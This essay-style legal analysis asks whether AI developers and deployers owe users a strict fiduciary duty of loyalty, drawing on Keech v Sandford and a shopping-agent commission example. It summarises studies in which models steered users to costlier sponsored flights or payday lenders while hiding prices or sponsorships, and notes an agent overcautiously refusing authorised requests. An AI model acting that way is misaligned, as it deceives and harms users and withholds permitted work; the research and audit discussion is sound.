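| Who owes the duty? | The fiduciary | The deployer | The developer and the deployer | The software agent, with its provider responsible for reasonable measures |
| What triggers it? | Acting for another person as a fiduciary | Marketing, design, self-presentation and actual reliance | Acting with authority that a user has delegated | A user's authorisation of an agent to act on a large platform |
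| Is harm needed? | No | Probably not | Yes for steering, no for data | Yes under the self-interest clause, no for data or for defeating reasonable expectations |
| Does disclosure or consent suffice? | Only informed consent | Standard terms do not | Informed consent for other uses of data; disclosure of commercial ties required | No consent can waive the duties |
| What happens to the gain? | The fiduciary hands it over | Left to the courts' existing remedies, which can include repayment | No specific rule | No specific rule; fines count each affected user as a violation |

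The proposals differ most from *Keech* in the last row. Marks relies on existing fiduciary law, so a court that accepted the argument could presumably use existing remedies, including an order to repay profits. Neither the Stanford brief nor Warner's draft requires a company to repay such profits.

Warner's bill may still deter as strongly. An account of profits can take no more than the gain, but a fine that counts each affected user separately could be many times as large. The user is worse off than the infant in *Keech*, though, because the fine goes to the government. The FTC could also seek refunds under its existing powers, but only to redress injury to consumers, so it would again matter whether users had lost anything.

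Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits alone could enforce the duty, because users cannot see most breaches and each user loses little. Measuring a claim by the company's gain would spare users from proving a loss, but they would still have to discover the breach, and the gain from any one user may be as small as the loss.

### Courts now, or legislation first

Marks argues that courts can impose the duty without waiting for legislation, because judges have long decided whether new kinds of relationship are fiduciary by examining their facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues think a statute or regulation is necessary, because neither the developer nor the deployer is the user's legal agent. Under agency law, an agent acts for another person and under that person's control. The law treats software as a tool of the person using it, and the user does not directly control either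 company.

Many fiduciaries are not under their principal's control, so the point about agency, though fair, doesn't answer Marks. The infant in *Keech*, for example, had no control over the trustee. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes relationships that are fiduciary by legal category, such as trusteeship, from those that become fiduciary because of how they develop. A relationship of the second kind is fiduciary if one party expressly or implicitly undertook to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relied on that undertaking. Power over someone is not enough, since an employer has power over an employee but is not the employee's fiduciary.

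Lange thinks developers give such an undertaking by designing an assistant that expresses concern for its user and invites reliance. Companion apps are the clearest case, but Lange would also include a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, configured with custom instructions and trusted with personal information.

Marks is probably right that courts could start now, but the method fits the strict rule poorly. The trustee in *Keech* knew he was a trustee. Under Marks's test, a deployer might learn that it was a fiduciary only after a court had examined its advertising, its product's conversations and its users' habits, when it would be too late to ask for consent.

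A statute can settle in advance who is covered, which is a better reason for legislation than the claim Genasci Smith and colleagues make about agency law. They would model their statute on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which governs American workplace pensions and makes an organisation a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions.

### When several companies shape one agent

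Cheong and colleagues doubt that any one company fits the legal role, because agency law assumes one principal and one agent. With an AI agent, one company trains the model, another may host it, a third adds instructions and tools, and the user writes a prompt. The user cannot see or change most of this and has no contract with most of the companies.

This also makes fault hard to prove. The same harmful output could result from careless testing, a risk the company knew about and ignored, or a restriction meant to prevent something worse. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing internal logs or the developer's hidden instructions to the model.

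Lange proposes that the companies that control an AI system should owe duties to its users, with each company's duties depending on what it controls. The company that sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in choosing them, and the company that monitors and revises the system would owe care and good faith in doing so. Companies that share control would share the duties. The pension statute divides responsibility by function in much the same way.

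Cheong and colleagues themselves cite laws that spread duties across several firms, including the EU's AI Act and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which covers advisers, broker-dealers and custodians. Their objection is therefore strong against treating one company as the user's agent for every purpose, but much weaker against giving each company a duty that matches what it does.

They also warn that undivided loyalty to the user could be dangerous, because an agent might ignore its safety limits to serve the user. The rules that grew out of *Keech* do not require this. They address a fiduciary's own interests and competing duties, and a company that stops its agent from helping with a crime is not profiting at the user's expense. The rules are harder to apply when a restriction described as a safety measure also protects the company's revenue. Riedl and Desai go further and treat a developer's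 own definition of harmlessness as an interference with loyalty, although they accept that an agent should not break the law for its user.

The strict rule would make some cases with several companies easier, because a court would not have to decide who caused a loss. It would look for a company that owed the user loyalty and gained from its position. A seller's payment to a deployer is easy to trace, but a developer's gain from training a model to keep people talking is much harder to trace because it is mixed into the developer's revenue from all its users.

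To address that problem, Lange proposes changing how the company works. A developer should eliminate a conflict if it can. If not, it should neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the teams that work on engagement from those that make design decisions affecting users, and by having outsiders review the training. If neither is possible, it should stop the conflicted activity. Lange doubts that neutralising will be easy, because it is hard with current methods to separate engagement from the goal a commercial assistant is trained towards.

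Lange's proposal is close to the strict no-conflict rule, since Lange counts a conflict as a breach even if it harms nobody. But Lange would enforce the rule through how the company is organised, and proposes no equivalent of the order that made the trustee in *Keech* hand over the lease.

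## What a strict rule would require of an AI agent

In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but chooses the $450 offer because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

Suppose the deal is that the seller pays the company a $20 commission. In one invented variant, the $450 seller is the only seller. In another, the $425 seller pays the commission, so the cheapest offer also earns the company money.

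Under a disclosure rule, the company may keep a commission if it tells the user before the purchase. Under a harm-based rule, it is liable only if the commission left the user worse off. Under the strict rule, it must hand over the commission unless the user gave informed consent.

| Who pays the commission? | Disclosure rule | Harm-based rule | Strict rule, without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dearer of two sellers | Company keeps $20 if it told the user | Company owes the $25 that the user overpaid | Company hands over $20 |
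| The only seller | Company keeps $20 if it told the user | Company keeps $20 | Company hands over $20 |
| The cheaper of two sellers | Company keeps $20 if it told the user | Company keeps $20 | Company hands over $20 |

When the more expensive seller pays the commission, recovering only the company's profit under the strict rule would give the user $5 less than the harm-based rule. But the user can also claim for the loss. Cheong and colleagues explain that an American agent who breaches a duty may owe compensation as well as the profit. The disclosure rule helps this user least, because a notice that the company earns a commission would satisfy it even if the user never heard about the $425 offer.

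The case with only one seller most resembles *Keech*. The user pays the only available price and loses nothing. The user also could not have received the commission, because the seller pays it to companies that bring in customers. The strict rule therefore gives the user a $20 windfall. Lord King's worry about incentives still applies, since a company that earns $20 from one seller has little reason to make its agent search for another.

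The strict rule is hardest to defend when the cheapest seller pays the commission, because the agent did what a loyal agent would have done. But the user can't tell whether the agent would still have chosen the $425 offer if the other seller had paid the commission instead. The commission may also have raised the price, since the seller might have charged $405 without it.

### How language models treat a paying seller

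*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models handle this kind of conflict. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines. Its hidden instructions suggested, but did not require, that it favour those airlines. It then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that brand preferences would not distort the results.

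Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% to those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that paid no commission. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they hid its price in 21% of cases on average and did not disclose the sponsorship in 65%. Claude 4.5 Opus, among the models that recommended sponsored flights least often, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. A company under a disclosure rule would be unwise to leave disclosure to the model.

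Wu and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A user in serious financial trouble then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, but every other model tested suggested them at least 60% of the time.

Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so their experiment shows what models do when a company asks them to favour a sponsor but doesn't measure how many companies ask. Cheong and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the results as a sign that self-dealing by providers is already appearing in practice. Wu and colleagues also note that they influenced the models only through written instructions and made price the main difference between the flights.

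In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on two OpenAI models and ten others that anyone can download. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the two OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. Asking for a table is therefore an easy defence for a user who suspects bias in a chat. It would help less with an agent that shops unsupervised, because the user would have to remember to ask, and the table could not include an offer that the agent never looked for.

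### Keeping payments away from the choice

The simplest way to comply with a strict rule is to refuse commissions or pass them on to the user. In the only-seller case, the user would pay $450 and get $20 back. The company could then charge the user a $20 fee. The user's total would still be $450, but the company's earnings would no longer depend on which seller its agent chose.

A company that still takes money from sellers, with its users' consent, could keep those payments from influencing the ranking of offers or the model's training. Telling the model to be loyal is a poor substitute. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended more, often in over 90% of trials. It is safer not to tell the model who the sponsors are.

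This separation is harder when the advertising is part of the answer. In ordinary search advertising, sellers bid for a position on the page. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction for advertising within the text a model generates, designed to serve both the platform's revenue and the user's benefit. Under the strict rule, a sensible balance between these aims would be no defence.

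The company would also have to limit how it uses the agent's information about the user. A seller who learned that the user would pay up to $500 could raise the price from $450 to $499, and might pay the company for the information. Finally, the company would need records an outsider could check, covering the offers the agent found, the instructions it followed, the model version and any payments from sellers.

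Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would require less than the strict rule does. A company with a conflict could disclose it, eliminate it, or decline to give the advice. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to mention the funding when a user asked about small-business loans.

OpenAI has promised part of this separation. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The company also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (instructions that users normally don't see) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. These promises are close to a no-conflict rule for the content of answers, but they are not a no-profit rule, because OpenAI can still earn money from advertisements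 shown alongside the answers.

The promise about system messages covers only OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions from a business that builds on those models above those from the business's customers. It also treats objectivity as a default that explicit instructions can override. A retailer could therefore probably tell its shopping agent to favour a sponsor, within the limits of OpenAI's other rules. OpenAI expects competition to punish businesses that restrict their users too much, but competition works poorly against steering that users cannot see.

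Users also have little contractual protection. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none committed the provider to a duty of loyalty. The same was generally true of paid plans.

### Gains without a clear price, and refusals

A $20 commission comes from one purchase, but much of an AI company's income is harder to divide up. Even a company funded by subscriptions could save money by quietly giving less computing power to users on cheaper plans. Cheong and colleagues count this as self-dealing, but a court would struggle to work out how much the company had saved on any one user.

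Advertising raises a similar problem. According to Maier and colleagues, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. If an advertiser pays for its advertisement to appear, regardless of what the user then buys, a court cannot easily tell how much a particular biased answer earned. The gain from training data is even harder to measure, because a record of one person's shopping might slightly improve a model that serves millions of people, but nobody could say how much of the later revenue came from it. The no-conflict rule is more useful than an account of profits in these cases, because a court or regulator can forbid a practice without calculating how much it earned.

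Refusing a request on legal or safety grounds is not self-dealing, since the refusal earns the company nothing. It does protect the company, and OpenAI lists avoiding "legal and reputational harm" among its goals for the *Model Spec*. But a trustee who refuses to break the law also avoids punishment, and that is not a profit from the trust. If the agent instead rejected one seller's product as unsafe and then bought another that carried a commission, the strict rule would apply to the commission, whatever reason the agent gave.

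### Rerunning a purchase without the commission

The argument for a strict rule depends on temptation and on evidence that the fiduciary controls, and AI agents change both. Software has no purse of its own, so money cannot tempt it as it tempts a trustee. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by varying the customer's wealth and setting the commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. They modelled the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

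P = σ(α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the customer's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but they responded much less consistently to the size of the commission. One possible reason is that many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could hardly raise the rate.

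Even if the software is indifferent to money, the temptation still affects the people who design it.

The change in evidence does more to weaken the case for a blanket ban, because an auditor can test whether a commission affects an AI agent's work by giving it the same task many times, with and without the commission. Nobody could rerun the trustee's dealings with the landlord in *Keech* to see whether he would have tried harder without his self-interest.

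Suppose the agent buys the $450 item in 70 of 100 runs with the commission and in 20 of 100 runs without it. If the commission never pushes the agent towards the cheaper offer, it caused about 50 of the 70 purchases of the $450 item. The company would then have to give up about $1,000 under a but-for test (50 × $20) and $1,400 under the strict rule (70 × $20). The auditor could also measure the agent's effort directly, which a court can rarely do with a trustee, by comparing how many sellers the agent checked in each set of runs.

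Users cannot run such a test because they would need the hidden instructions, the offers available at the time and the same version of the model. When Maier and colleagues retested GPT-4o, it recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, while the original figures implied about 71%. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

Even experts can get the test wrong. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, when the original work implied about 65%. They had used another model to classify the answers and had not let it write enough to finish its reasoning. A company auditing its own agent could make the same mistake and conclude that the agent was loyal.

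Bias from training is harder to detect. If a company had trained its model to prefer certain sellers, runs with and without the commission in the instructions would look the same. An auditor could swap the sellers' names instead. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes such a test on a model that predicts how relevant an advertisement is to a search. Across 878 matched pairs of searches and job advertisements, the average predicted relevance was 65.8% with one job platform as the advertiser and 63.1% with another. Name-swapping can therefore reveal a preference even when no payment is visible. But outsiders cannot fully check the published figures, because they include undisclosed adjustments to protect proprietary information.

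Existing tests of loyalty are also much less thorough than such an audit would need to be. Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. The model under test, GPT-4o mini, first received a contract that spelled out its duties. Another model then judged its answers and passed it on 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In some of the failures, the agent was too cautious and refused requests that the user had authorised.

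Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced the agent. The agent passed all three, but the standard prohibited payments only from influencing a recommendation "without disclosure", so a perfect score would not show compliance with the strict rule. Greenwood also warns that the scenarios are not a sample of real use, that GPT-4o mini was tested in place of an actual product, and that nobody has measured how much the judging model's verdicts vary between runs.

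Reruns therefore support making the company prove that a commission had no influence more than they support making the user prove that it did. In the only-seller case, the agent would buy from the same seller in every run, with or without the commission, so a but-for test would let the company keep every payment. Even a perfect audit would not settle whether it should, because that depends on whether the objection is to the commission's influence or to the gain itself. The majority in *Rukhadze* held that the gain belongs to the principal.

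### Free services and consent by clicking

Commissions and advertising help pay for services that users get free. If a strict rule removed that income, some companies would start charging, and some users would go without. Wu and colleagues reply that a service with advertising is probably worth much less to its users than one without. In the version of the flight test that Maier and colleagues describe, a user who bought the sponsored ticket would pay at least $500 more than for the alternative, even though the advice was free. The reply is weaker in the only-seller case, where the user pays nothing extra and a ban might end a useful free service.

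Such a service could continue with the user's informed consent, but a click on general terms is poor evidence of that consent. A user who agrees that the company may receive commissions still doesn't know which sellers will pay them, how much they will pay or what other offers the agent will find. The company could disclose these details in a notice before each purchase, for example that this seller pays it $20 and that another seller charges $425. Few users would then agree to pay the first seller's price of $450, but frequent notices would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

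A standing permission with clear limits might work better. Greenwood pairs the model contract with a file in which users set spending limits and list approved and excluded sellers. A user could add consent to commissions of up to 5% of the price, provided the agent always buys the cheapest matching item it can find. This would cover the $20 commission from the only seller or from the cheaper of two sellers, but not from the more expensive one. The user would know the maximum commission and its condition before any conflict arose. No court has yet decided whether this would count as full disclosure, and a child using the agent could not consent, just as the infant in *Keech* could not.

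Consent also means less when every provider offers similar terms. Greenwood thinks these terms reflect market choices and could change, because companies that sell software to law firms already offer different ones. They often agree to act as a firm's confidential agent within set limits, since otherwise lawyers using the software might lose legal protection for their communications with clients. Greenwood suggests that AI companies could sell the same commitment to anyone as a premium service, though users of free services would still lack it.
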